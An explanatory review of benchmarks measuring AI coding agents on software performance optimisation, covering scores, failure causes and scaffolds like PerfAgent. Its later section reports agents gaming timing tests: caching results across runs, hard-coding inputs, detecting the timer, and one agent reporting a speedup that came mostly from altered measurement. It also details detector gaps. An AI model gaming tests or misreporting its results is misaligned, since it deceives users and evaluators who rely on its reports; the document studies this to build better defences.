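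GPT-5.2 beat the engineer on 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks but passed only 27% of GSO's. GSO's pass mark is more lenient, so the gap might be even larger if both benchmarks used it.

The likely reasons are GSO's harder tasks and its hidden tests. The SWE-fficiency figure is probably closer to how agents would do on a typical merged optimisation in a scientific Python library, but it may be somewhat too high because agents can see the workload.

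Success at fixing bugs poorly predicted these results, at least for smaller models. GPT-5 mini scored 62.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but on SWE-fficiency it broke tests in 45% of tasks and beat the engineer in only 13%.

### A higher score under different conditions

In June 2026, MiniMax M3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, scored 0.348 on Ma and colleagues' benchmark, about one and a half times Opus 4.5's score. MiniMax ran the test itself, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as the scaffold, and allowed each task one processor core, 2 GB of memory and two hours. Ma and colleagues had used OpenHands and allowed each task four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and three hours.

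M3 had fewer resources than the other models, which makes its score more impressive. But the scaffold may have helped, and the smaller machine may have changed the ratios. A patch that spreads work over several cores gives no speedup on a single-core machine, so an engineer's patch of this kind would be easier to match there. We can't separate these effects without M3's results on individual tasks.

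It's also unclear how much better M3 did on ordinary tasks. If Opus 4.5 had matched the engineer on its single worst task, it would have scored about 0.34, almost the same as M3. M3 may have been better across hundreds of tasks, or it may mainly have avoided one or two very bad failures. Knowing what share of M3's patches broke tests or beat the engineer would help settle this, but MiniMax gives only the overall score. Another AI system, DuoDiscover, has reportedly reached about twice the engineers' speed, so 0.348 is not a limit for AI systems.

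### Older results from SWE-Perf and FormulaCode

Nearly all the published results on SWE-Perf and FormulaCode are for models from 2025 or earlier. On SWE-Perf, He and colleagues measured an average gain of 10.85% from the engineers' patches and 2.26% from the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands. The same model reached only 0.41% in Agentless, which takes it through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it choose its own.

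When He and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the right files and asked for an answer in one go, it reached 1.24%. It did better in OpenHands, where it had to find the slow code itself but could run and revise its work. This was partly because it produced correct patches for more tasks, 78% in OpenHands compared with 61% when the files were supplied. Its average gain per correct patch was also larger, at about 2.9% compared with 2.0%. In Agentless, the gain per correct patch was only about 0.6%, so the choice of scaffold mattered a lot.

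The other nine models all achieved smaller gains when given the files, ranging from 0.41% for OpenAI's o1 to 1.76% for Claude Sonnet 4. A later model, MiniMax M2.1, scored 3.1% on He and colleagues' benchmark, but it's unclear which scaffold it used.

The best of these results are between a fifth and a third of the engineers' gain. However, most of SWE-Perf's reference speedups are so unreliable that this gap is not good evidence that the models lack skill.

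On FormulaCode, the engineers' patches made a project's workloads 1.104× as fast on average. Sehgal and colleagues tested four models from 2025 in seven combinations with OpenHands and Terminus 2:

| Scaffold | Model | Speedup | Advantage over the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.054× | −0.011 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 1.083× | −0.021 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3 Coder | 1.035× | −0.030 |
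| Terminus 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.099× | −0.041 |
| Terminus 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.096× | −0.043 |
| Terminus 2 | Qwen 3 Coder | 1.068× | −0.045 |
| Terminus 2 | GPT-5 | 1.059× | −0.050 |

All seven made the code faster, but none did as well as the engineers. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest by speedup when run in Terminus 2 and by advantage when run in OpenHands.

Sehgal and colleagues also divide each agent's advantage over the engineer by a combined standard deviation of their speedups across workloads. The results range from −0.05 to −0.15, so the average shortfall was small compared with the differences between workloads. Even 2025 models were not far behind by this measure, but most of a project's workloads hardly depend on any one patch, which keeps all the differences small.

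It seems unlikely that these models relied heavily on remembered patches. FormulaCode's tasks date from October 2017 to November 2025, so Sehgal and colleagues could check whether models did better on older tasks, whose solutions might be in their training data. They found minimal effects, though with only 108 tasks in the test, they would probably have missed a modest advantage.

### What ten submissions achieve together

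*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* combined the results of ten public submissions to find out whether a task is beyond all current agents or only some of them, which individual scores don't show. Each submission used a different model or configuration in OpenHands. The study used only the 450 replay-valid tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency, with data up to April 30, 2026.

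| Best result among the ten submissions | GSO (39 tasks) | SWE-fficiency (411 tasks) | Both (450 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat the engineer | 30 (77%) | 354 (86%) | 384 (85%) |
| Fell short of the engineer | 9 (23%) | 57 (14%) | 66 (15%) |

Every task had at least one patch that passed the tests, and 449 of the 450 had a correct patch that was faster than the old code. Because 91% of the tasks come from SWE-fficiency, the combined figure of 85% mainly reflects results on that benchmark.

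No single agent comes close to 85%. The best one beat the engineer on 52% of the full set of SWE-fficiency tasks, and the best agent on GSO at the time passed 41%. Combining submissions raises the figure because the models succeed on partly different tasks, and a task counts if any of them solves it. The combined figure also uses the best of ten measurements for each task, so a patch that is slightly slower than the engineer's has more chances to measure as faster.

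A team could try something similar by running ten agents and keeping the fastest correct patch. It would need a way to time the candidates and test them thoroughly, but not the engineer's patch. It would also have to pay for ten runs, and it might choose a patch that fails tests it didn't think to run. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their count as an optimistic estimate, not the result of any one system.

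The combined count also shows that models tend to struggle with the same tasks. According to published counts for eight of the ten submissions, each beat the engineer on between 38 and 259 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks. If these successes were spread at random, at least one of the eight would beat the engineer on more than 98% of tasks. All ten together did so on only 86% of the replay-valid tasks.

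On the 66 tasks where all ten submissions fell short, the best patch was usually close. The median best patch reached 85.3% of the engineer's speedup on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency. Of the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks in this group, 27 had a patch that reached at least 90%. But on eight the best patch reached only 10% to 50%, and on one it reached less than 10%.

The ten submissions made 660 attempts on these 66 tasks. Of those, 451 (68%) were correct and made the code faster, though not by as much as the engineer had. Another 46 were correct but no faster, 160 produced patches that failed the tests or another check, and 3 didn't finish.

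## Why agents' patches fall short, and what makes them faster

Many of the agents' patches are correct and make the code faster, but not by as much as the engineer's. Researchers give four main explanations for this gap: agents edit the wrong functions, stop too early, avoid compiled code, and add local shortcuts where the engineer restructured the code. Most of the measurements behind these explanations come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and results from 2026 suggest that some of the explanations still hold better than others.

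### Editing the wrong functions

Ma and colleagues divided the engineers' speedups among the functions the engineers had edited, then checked whether the agent had edited them too. More than 68% of the engineers' gains came from functions the agent didn't edit. The agent and the engineer edited the same file more than 55% of the time, so the agent often found the right file but changed something else in it.

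Missing this much can greatly reduce the speedup. Suppose an engineer cuts a workload from 100 milliseconds to 20, and 68% of the 80 milliseconds saved comes from functions the agent doesn't change. If the agent matches the engineer everywhere else, its version takes about 74 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.34× against the engineer's 5×, or a ratio of about 0.27.

In a pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked in a different file from the engineer. The engineer changed a function close to the one the user calls, while the model tried to speed up a function several calls further down. The model's patch fell short of the engineer's speedup because most of the avoidable time was spent higher in the call chain.

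The 68% figure probably overstates how much speed agents lose this way, because an agent and an engineer can often save the same time in different places. If one function calls another a million times, an engineer might make the inner function faster, while an agent might make the outer function call it less often. The measure would count the engineer's whole gain as missed, even if the agent's version ran just as fast. The figure also describes models from 2025, one of which, GPT-5.2, beat the engineer on about half of the tasks.

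Ma and colleagues also found that agents did worse on slow workloads and on tasks where the engineer had achieved a large speedup, but that the length of the engineer's patch made little difference. They conclude that agents have more trouble with localisation, or deciding where to intervene, than with writing a large change. The result for large speedups is partly arithmetic, since an agent that doubled the speed of everything would get a ratio of 1 where the engineer reached 2× and 0.02 where the engineer reached 100×. The result for patch length doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

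Sometimes the agent finds the right function but misjudges why it is slow. In one GSO task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up NumPy's function for counting substrings by spreading the work over several processors. Python normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time, and starting separate processes takes longer than a short string operation, so the code became slower. After several failures, the model decided that NumPy's string operations were "already highly optimized" and recommended keeping the original, although an engineer had already found a way to make them faster.

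### Stopping after the first gain

SWE-fficiency allows 100 actions per task, but when an agent's patch was slower than the engineer's, the median run had used only 30 to 50. Ma and colleagues call this "satisficing", meaning the agent accepts the first measurable speedup instead of looking for a larger one. Shetty and colleagues saw the same thing on GSO with o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with 200 or more steps available, 75% of runs ended before step 100.

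Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose an approach early and made large edits before exploring alternatives, while o4-mini used most of its steps to read code, often without settling on a change. More steps wouldn't necessarily have helped either model.

The shortest runs on SWE-fficiency were those in which the agent beat the engineer, probably because easy tasks take few steps. Testing whether agents stop too early therefore requires making them continue, which *PerfAgent*, by Deng and colleagues, did with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Its software asked the model for up to four more patches after the first. On GSO, the average speedup over the original code rose from 2.5× for the first patch to 6.4× for the fifth. The code could clearly still be made much faster when the model first tried to stop, but the extra attempts alone don't explain the increase, because the model also received profiles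 and test results between patches.

### Avoiding compiled code

o4-mini's results on GSO depended heavily on the programming language. With ten attempts per task, it solved 21.4% of the 42 tasks in which the engineer had edited only Python, and 4.0% of the 60 tasks that involved languages such as C, C++ or Cython.

Part of the reason is that when the engineer had changed C or C++ files, o4-mini changed no such files about 40% of the time. One task was to speed up a NumPy operation that subtracts values at chosen positions in an array. NumPy implements this operation in C. The model scrolled through the C files but then wrote a Python function to override the operation, leaving the slow C code unchanged.

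Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite in 9.2% of cases, editing C code although the engineer had needed only Python. It also made basic mistakes in C, such as miscalculating memory addresses in Pillow code that processes several pixels at once, which crashed the program. Shetty and colleagues attribute 25–30% of agents' failures to working at the wrong level, either too close to the user's call or too far below it.

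Tasks with compiled code may also be harder for other reasons, such as needing larger changes, so the difference between 21.4% and 4.0% doesn't measure avoidance alone. The relative gap has since narrowed. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, using OpenHands with a single attempt, solved 31.0% of the Python-only tasks and 11.7% of the others after patches that exploited the test were removed. Its success rate was a little under three times as high on Python-only tasks as on the rest, compared with about five times as high for o4-mini.

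### Shortcuts in place of structural changes

Agents often add a quick route for an easy case, or a cache, and leave the slow code in place for everything else. Ma and colleagues call this tendency "convenience bias". Engineers more often reduce the work for every element, for example by replacing a Python loop with one operation on the whole array or by moving the loop into compiled code. In Ma and colleagues' main example, the Arrow comparison in pandas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved a 2.3× speedup and the engineer achieved 20.5×.

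Shetty and colleagues had a language model help classify agents' runs, and it found such minimal changes in nearly 30% of o4-mini's. In more than 60% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent edited at most 15% as many lines as the engineer. A short patch isn't necessarily a poor one, though, and some of the engineers' lines were formatting or documentation. The individual patches are better evidence:

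- Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up Pillow by adding a compiler setting that turns on aggressive optimisation. Pillow's normal build already used optimised settings, so this achieved nothing.
- o4-mini repeatedly edited the file that Python runs when a program imports a package, and used it to replace library functions with its own versions. One replacement formatted monthly dates quickly if the user hadn't asked for a particular format, and called the old function in all other cases.

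A maintainer would probably reject the second patch even if it were fast, because nobody would look there for the date-formatting code. In the most extreme cases, a shortcut works only for the input in the timing script, so users with other inputs get no speedup.

The same preference for shortcuts can produce good patches. The engineer's solution is sometimes a cache, and a fast path is worthwhile if it handles most users' data. But the 2025 models seem to have lacked a reason to keep optimizing once a shortcut worked.

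### What still holds in 2026

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* looked at the 66 tasks on which none of the ten submissions had matched the engineer by April 2026. To test whether the agents had fallen short by choosing the wrong kind of optimisation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the agents' fastest correct patch and the engineer's patch for each task. Each patch went into one of several broad categories, such as a better algorithm, better use of memory, or a change to how the software is built. Chen and colleagues then checked the labels against the code.

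In 32 of the 66 tasks, the agents' best patch used the same category of optimisation as the engineer's but was still slower. In another 32 it used a different category, and in the remaining two it contained no visible optimisation. Agents matched the engineer's category most often when the engineer had improved an algorithm (21 of 31 tasks) and much less often when they had improved memory use (3 of 12).

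| Best patch compared with the engineer's | Tasks | Median share of the engineer's speedup | Reached at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 32 | 89.8% | 16 |
| Different category | 32 | 81.1% | 11 |

Choosing the same category as the engineer helped a little, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for coming close to the engineer's speedup. Eleven patches in a different category came within 10% of that speedup, while four in the same category didn't reach half of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap has more to do with how agents carry out an idea than with which idea they choose. Agents often find a useful idea but don't apply it as widely or as carefully as the engineer did.

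That reading is reasonable, but it has two limits. The categories are broad, so two patches that both improve an algorithm may do so in different functions, and the comparison can't rule out that the agent was working in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues also selected the best of ten patches for each task, which removes most of the attempts that went badly wrong. A single run by one model will still fail in more ordinary ways, such as breaking a test.

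Evidence on newer models comes from a benchmark with no engineers' patches for comparison. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents 32 scientific programs, most of them adapted from supercomputing competitions, and eight hours to make each one faster. The agents could change a program's source code, compiler settings and libraries. They could also run a public test that checked the program's results and reported its running time, but the final score came from private inputs.

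Correctness was no longer the main obstacle. Of the 512 final programs, 472 were correct, but only 346 were both correct and at least 1.25× as fast as the original. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, reaching 1.25× on all 32 tasks and 2× on 23 of them. GPT-6.1 Terra was also correct on all 32 but reached 2× on only eight. Access to a correctness test must have helped, and these results can't show how close the agents came to an expert. Still, they fit the pattern in the 66 tasks, where most agents can now produce a correct patch with some speedup and differ mainly in how large the speedup is.

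Liu and colleagues also examined 476 final programs that five agents, including Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had produced on an earlier version of the benchmark. The agents changed the calculation itself or reused earlier results in 225 programs. They ran work in parallel or processed several numbers at once in 132, and tuned the compiler or build settings in only 40. One agent's version of GROMACS, which simulates molecules, ran at between 0.29× and 2.12× the original speed depending only on how Liu and colleagues built and ran it. Agents therefore seem to have neglected a real opportunity in build settings, although changing a compiler setting did not help in the Pillow task.

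Another experiment suggests why depth is hard to achieve. In QiboTN, a program that simulates quantum circuits, one change sped the code up by only 1.01× on its own but by 6.4× once another change was in place. An agent that tries one idea at a time and keeps only those that help would discard this one. To find the combination, it would have to understand why the first change had so little effect, or return to discarded ideas later.

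### More attempts, more steps or a ready-made plan

The simplest remedy is to let the agent do more work. Shetty and colleagues compared two ways of spending up to 400 steps per GSO task, either in one long attempt or in eight separate attempts of 50 steps each:

| Model | One attempt of 400 steps | Eight attempts of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.96% | 8.82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.95% | 11.76% |

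Separate attempts worked much better than long ones. A model that starts again may look at a different function or try a different idea, while a long attempt tends to continue along its original path. But the comparison somewhat favors separate attempts, because most long attempts ended before step 100 with steps left unused, and a task counts as solved if any of the eight separate patches passes the hidden tests. The gains from more attempts shrank after about eight, and ten attempts brought the models to roughly 15%.

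Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini plans based on the engineers' patches, so that it didn't have to decide what to do. The plans raised its score on a single attempt only from under 4% to 5.7%, and its score with five attempts by 9%.

Some plans may have been too vague, since o4-mini wrote them after seeing the engineer's patch. But the result suggests that finding the code to change isn't the whole problem, at least for models of that generation. SWE-Perf's results also suggest this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse there when given the right files and one chance to answer than when working as an agent in OpenHands.

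### A profiler and a loop

PerfAgent gives an ordinary coding agent better information and makes it continue after its first success. Deng and colleagues designed it to address three weaknesses they saw in existing agents, which missed the real bottleneck, stopped too soon, and tested their changes too narrowly. Many agents either didn't profile at all or used Python's built-in profiler, which slows the program down and can't profile inside compiled code.

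The software works in a loop:

1. It runs the workload repeatedly for ten seconds under py-spy, a profiler that records 100 times a second which functions are active, including those in compiled code.
2. It removes the samples from the setup step and groups the rest by function. For each function, it lists its own time, its total time and the chain of calls that led to it. It also marks code that belongs to other libraries, so that the agent doesn't try to edit it.
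3. A separate call to a language model shortens this to a summary in plain English, because the full output would bury the important parts.
4. The agent reads the summary, edits the repository and submits a patch.
5. The software rebuilds the project and runs the tests that the agent's changes affect. On GSO, this means running 66% to 99% fewer tests than the full suite. If the build or a test fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again.
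6. If everything passes, the software measures the speedup, profiles the new version, and asks the agent to continue with the updated summary.

The loop ends after five submissions or when the agent has spent $5 on the task. The final answer is the fastest correct patch, even if the agent submitted others after it.

The GSO task on NumPy's string replacement shows how the profile changes what the agent does. GPT-5.1 began with a fast path in C for simple arguments, which gave a 1.40× speedup. It then added a Python shortcut that avoided converting an array, which raised the speedup to 2.36×. The new profile showed that most of the time still went into creating a temporary object for each string in the array, which no change in Python could avoid. So the model wrote a dedicated C function for the replacement, as the engineer had, and reached 5.56×. The next profile showed a repeated scan for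 the length of each string, and removing it raised the speedup to 5.87×. A fifth attempt reached 5.85×, so the software kept the fourth. In OpenHands, the same model stopped after its first fast path.

Deng and colleagues tested parts of the loop separately with GPT-5.1. They used all 102 GSO tasks and SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks. On both benchmarks they applied GSO's pass mark of 95% of the engineer's speed and removed patches that exploited the test:

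| Setup | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent | 17.7% | 39% |
| Instructions in the prompt on how to profile | 16.7% | 44% |
| Loop with timings only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Loop with timings and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Loop with timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent (timings, tests and profiles) | 39.2% | 74% |

Telling the model its measured speedup and asking for more helped even without profiles. Some of that gain may come from the scaffold, because Deng and colleagues built their loop on a simpler scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent, and compared it with OpenHands. Adding profiles helped further on both benchmarks and led the model to work in compiled code more often. PerfAgent edited compiled code on 48% of GSO tasks, compared with 31% for OpenHands. The success rate rose from 11.7% to 31.7% on tasks outside Python and from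 31.0% to 50.0% on Python-only tasks.

Giving the model test results without profiles led to correct patches more often but lowered the GSO score from 29.4% to 20.6%. Perhaps the model became more cautious when it saw tests fail but had no profile showing where it could gain more speed. Chance may also have contributed, since the drop is nine tasks out of 102. When the model also had profiles, the test results seem to have made ambitious changes safer, and the full version did best on both benchmarks.

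When Deng and colleagues only explained in the prompt how to use the profiler, the GSO score was slightly below that of OpenHands. The score was higher when the software ran the profiler after every patch and gave the model the results.

The overall improvement on GSO is too large to be luck. PerfAgent matched the engineer on 27 tasks where OpenHands didn't, while OpenHands did so on only seven where PerfAgent didn't. Before exploits were removed, PerfAgent solved 45 tasks (44.1%), as many as the newer Claude Opus 4.7. The better workflow therefore raised GPT-5.1's score about as much as switching to one of the best models of 2026 would have.

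The improvement on SWE-fficiency-Lite may look larger than it is. GPT-5.1's 26% in OpenHands is surprisingly low, given that the models just before and after it, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, beat the engineer outright on 46% and 52% of the full benchmark. The sample of tasks and the machines differed, but the baseline patches may also have been unusually weak. PerfAgent's 74% is still well above all of these figures. PerfAgent also had an advantage it lacked on GSO, because it chose its fastest patch with the same script that determined its score.

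To test whether more attempts could explain the gains, Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times per task and kept the patch that did best on the benchmark's own hidden evaluation. This raised its GSO score to only 26.5%, at an average cost of $11.01 per task. PerfAgent reached 39.2% for $2.88, without access to that evaluation. The gap was smaller on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where the best of five scored 68% and PerfAgent scored 74% at less than half the cost. Feedback seems to matter most on GSO's harder tasks, where another attempt without new information often fails in the same way.

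PerfAgent had a $5 limit per task, and on SWE-fficiency-Lite it often spent most of that on reading code and running tests. It reached a fifth submission on only six of the 100 tasks. Raising the limit to $10 improved the score only slightly, from 74% to 77%.

How well the method works also depends on the model. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, improved from 22% to 32% on SWE-fficiency-Lite but only from 3.9% to 5.9% on GSO, a difference of two tasks. According to Deng and colleagues, open models had trouble finding the relevant information in the profiles and using it to optimise the code. Something similar happened when o4-mini received ready-made plans. Knowing which code is slow is most useful to a model that can write a faster version. Nobody seems to have tested the loop on the strongest models of late 2026, which may already do more profiling on their own.

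### Searching through many candidates

PerfAgent improves one patch at a time, up to five times. Other systems generate many versions of the code and search among them. *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026) uses profiles of a Java program to choose the functions that take the most time, then has a language model propose many edits to each. It discards versions that don't build or that fail the tests, and concentrates on the lines of development that have worked best so far. On a large business codebase, it made seven functions 15.22× as fast on average. It beat a single request to a language model on five of them. This is encouraging, but seven functions are too few to show how reliable the advantage is.

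Another option is to give agents a more disciplined process. Heidelberg University's *Agentic Algorithm Engineering (AAE)* is a set of instructions for Claude Code and Codex that makes the agent state a testable hypothesis before each experiment and check the output after each change. The researchers report that it made two established research programs much faster. VieCut, which finds the smallest cut through a network, ran 8.9× as fast with every result unchanged, and a graph-partitioning program ran 3.9× as fast with no loss of quality. Without runs of the same agents under ordinary instructions, though, we can't tell how much the method contributed.

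Long searches risk overfitting to the benchmark that guides them. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine. The agent fitted the engine heavily to one benchmark until it learned that a hidden one existed.

A long search also needs a fast way to judge each candidate. A SWE-fficiency workload may take only a few seconds, but rebuilding a library and running thousands of tests takes much longer, which limits how many ideas an agent can try. DuoDiscover, which Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues introduced in October 2026, has its agents search for a better solution while also building a quick measurement that predicts how well a candidate will do in the full evaluation.

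Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, adapted DuoDiscover to hardware design. In their version, a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, decides which directions to pursue and starts several workers. Each worker edits its own copy of the design and writes its own quick tests, called yardsticks, to reject weak ideas. It submits only promising candidates for a slower, trusted evaluation. The orchestrator sees those results and can start new workers or have one worker combine the designs of several others.

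Their task was to design a prefetcher, the part of a processor that fetches data before a program asks for it. A full evaluation took more than a day, roughly 10 to 100 times as long as in the software benchmarks for which Agarwal and colleagues had built DuoDiscover. A yardstick took between one second and 34 minutes. Over about 13 days, the workers screened an estimated 19,800 candidates with yardsticks. Of these, 1,521 went on to an intermediate evaluation lasting a few hours, and 22 to the full one. The final design made programs 9.2% faster than the baseline on average, compared with 3.5% for the best human entry in a 2026 competition.

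A quick measurement is useful only if it ranks candidates in roughly the right order. Kon and colleagues checked whether their intermediate evaluation did this, using eight published designs. Running the same programs for a shorter time kept the ranking almost unchanged, but running fewer programs changed which design ranked first. The same risk exists for software. A benchmark that times only small arrays, for example, could lead the search to a patch that slows down large ones.

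On SWE-fficiency, DuoDiscover reportedly reached about twice the engineers' speed. How impressive this is depends on which tasks the figure covers and how they were averaged. Under the official formula with all 498 tasks, a ratio below 0.004 on a single task would rule out a score of 2, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task. To score 2, a system would have to avoid every severe failure and beat the engineers by a wide margin on most tasks.

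An ordinary average of 2 would be much easier to reach. Nine tasks with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 11 average 2, although the system would have beaten the engineer only once. A selected set of tasks could also leave out the worst failures. The result is therefore comparable with Opus 4.5's 0.225 or MiniMax M3's 0.348 only if it uses the same tasks and the same harmonic mean. Those two scores also come from one attempt of at most three hours per task, while a search with many workers and thousands of candidates could use far more computing.

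## Speedups that exploit the test

A search system such as DuoDiscover keeps whichever candidates lower the measured time, so it can keep a test exploit, which is a patch that lowers that time without making the software faster for its users. In one run from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent had to make a matrix multiplication run 4× as fast. It reported a 5.1× speedup, but 4.7× of that came from changes to the measurement, and the multiplication itself hardly got faster.

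Timed tests can be exploited because they rarely use the software as people do. To even out noise, a timing script usually repeats one operation many times on the same data. Suppose the operation takes 100 milliseconds and the script runs it ten times. A patch that saves the first result and returns it the other nine times lowers the average to about 10 milliseconds, an apparent 10× speedup. Someone who runs the operation once still waits 100 milliseconds. A correctness test won't detect the exploit because the output is correct every time.

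### The range of exploits

The mildest exploit is a fast path that applies only to the visible input. Ma and colleagues saw patches that hard-coded the shapes and data types of the workload's arrays, so a slightly different input would get no speedup. Storing results between timing runs is more artificial, since the gain depends on the script repeating the same computation.

Other exploits make the software worse. Shetty and Jain (2025), two of GSO's creators, found patches that deleted features, and Ma and colleagues found one that replaced a basic NumPy function for the whole program, which breaks other code that relies on it. The most extreme patches interfere with the evaluation itself, or detect when someone is timing the code and run faster only then.

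How common each exploit is depends on what a benchmark fails to prevent. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which tests agents on routines for graphics processors, rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) as exploits. Using less precise numbers than the task required was the most common type, at 6.4% of all submissions, while reusing stored results accounted for only 1.6%.

### GSO's HackDetector

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain announced HackDetector, which automatically detects exploits in GSO. For each patch an agent writes, it assembles a file with the relevant tests, the engineer's patch, the agent's patch and short criteria for telling improvements from exploits. GPT-5, set to reason at length, then uses the file to judge the agent's patch several times independently, giving reasons each time. HackDetector adopts the majority verdict and uses the share of verdicts that agree as its confidence, so four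 out of five gives 0.8.

Shetty and Jain ran the detector on every GSO attempt by a group of recent models. On average, it flagged 30% of a model's attempts as exploits. Exploits that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests caught only about two fifths of the exploits. For o3, as many as 30% of attempts were exploits that passed the tests.

Most of these patches weren't fast enough to count as solutions. Only 1–5% of attempts were exploits that met GSO's 95% pass mark. Shetty and Jain conclude that most exploits are crude tricks that fail a strict speed requirement. They are probably right, but few patches of any kind met the requirement in 2025, so the exploit rate would have fallen anyway. o3 solved at most 12 of the 102 tasks, so even three or four exploits would have been a large share of its successes.

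Removing the exploits changed the rankings. o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. Scores were so close at the time that a model could drop several places by losing a few tasks.

To validate the detector, Shetty and Jain manually checked hundreds of the exploits it had flagged and adjusted the criteria. This is a good way to find false alarms, but it can't reveal exploits that the judge missed, because those patches never reached the human reviewers. They don't report how often either error occurred. Taking several votes reduces random mistakes, but it won't help if GPT-5 consistently misjudges some type of patch. Seeing the engineer's patch could also bias the judge against a valid solution that works differently. GPT-5 was also one of the models on the leaderboard, so it judged some of its own patches.

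*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some independent support for using a model as the judge. It compared model judges with human reviewers on programming problems that were easy to cheat on. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. But cheating there often meant writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files, which is easier to recognise than a cache that might be a real improvement.

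### SWE-fficiency's checks and what they miss

Ma and colleagues added two checks to SWE-fficiency after seeing agents exploit early versions of the benchmark. One marks a patch as incorrect if it adds code that identifies the calling function, since a patch could use this to recognise the timing script. The check examines only lines the agent added, because many mature projects already contain such code for good reasons. It also ignores separate scripts the agent wrote for debugging. Only one of the engineers' patches uses this kind of code, to improve a pandas function that locates the source of warnings and errors.

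The other check runs each timing repetition in a separate process. Every repetition starts from the same memory state, so a result stored in memory during one isn't available to the next. But one repetition can contain several calls. A pandas workload that Ma and colleagues use as an example makes five, so a patch could still do the work once and reuse the result four times. That could make the code appear up to 5× faster, which is more than enough to beat many engineers' patches.

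Deng and colleagues found this weakness in practice when they tested *PerfAgent*. They combined SWE-fficiency's check for caller detection with a judge like GSO's, and reviewed every flagged patch by hand. One of their agents received only its measured times and a request to continue. It reached 95% of the engineer's speed on 62 of the 100 tasks in SWE-fficiency-Lite, but 18 of those patches were exploits, leaving 44. Fourteen of these exploits kept results or other information between runs. Another skipped most of the work, but only on very large arrays, which the project's tests didn't cover.

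Deng and colleagues then changed the timing to count only the first run, and reran the agent. It reached the mark on 49 tasks, three of them through exploits, leaving 46 real successes. The raw score fell by 13 points, but the number of real successes stayed about the same. Timing a single run adds noise, which Deng and colleagues put at less than 3% of the running time on average.

The same detector gives a comparison between two models, both with and without PerfAgent's loop of profiles and tests:

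| Model and setup | GSO: patches that met the mark | Of these, exploits | SWE-fficiency-Lite: patches that met the mark | Of these, exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in OpenHands | 21 | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 in PerfAgent | 45 | 5 | 75 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 in OpenHands | 10 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 in PerfAgent | 11 | 5 | 46 | 14 |

About 31% of Kimi K2's apparent successes were exploits, compared with 5% of GPT-5.1's. PerfAgent times only the first run, but Kimi K2 evidently still used exploits there. Its raw score on SWE-fficiency-Lite rose by 20 points in PerfAgent, and half of that rise came from exploits.

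### Auditing the agent's steps in PERFOPT-Bench

PERFOPT-Bench, from July 2026, checks large speedups more thoroughly than the other benchmarks. Its 12 tasks are C programs with a median length of about 15,000 lines. A language model adapted them from open-source code and introduced flaws to slow them down, such as poor compiler settings, a bad data layout in memory or missing parallelism. Cui and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of the candidate tasks based on a trial agent's attempts, and an expert chose the final 12 from about 28.

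The agent sees the program, a description of the problem and a test script, but not the correctness tests. The score is the verified speedup, which counts only if the program passes those tests. Suspicious results must also pass an expert's audit of the code and the agent's steps. The benchmark has no human engineer's patch to compare with, so its scores don't measure how close agents are to experts.

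Cui and colleagues tested five models in seven combinations with scaffolds. They gave each combination a point for every task on which it was fastest, and split the point for ties:

| Scaffold | Model | Points (of 12) | Average verified speedup (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 9.2× |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 8.2× |
| OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5 | 7.4× |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.5 | 6.7× |
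| OpenCode | GLM-5.1 | 0 | 9.9× |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 5.7× |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 3.1× |

GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the highest average speedup, though it did not come first on any task. Its average is the highest because it leaves out two tasks where GLM-5.1 has no valid result and no speedup exceeded 2.3×. On the nine tasks where both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in OpenCode have results, GPT-5.5 averaged about 13.7× and GLM-5.1 about 9.8×.

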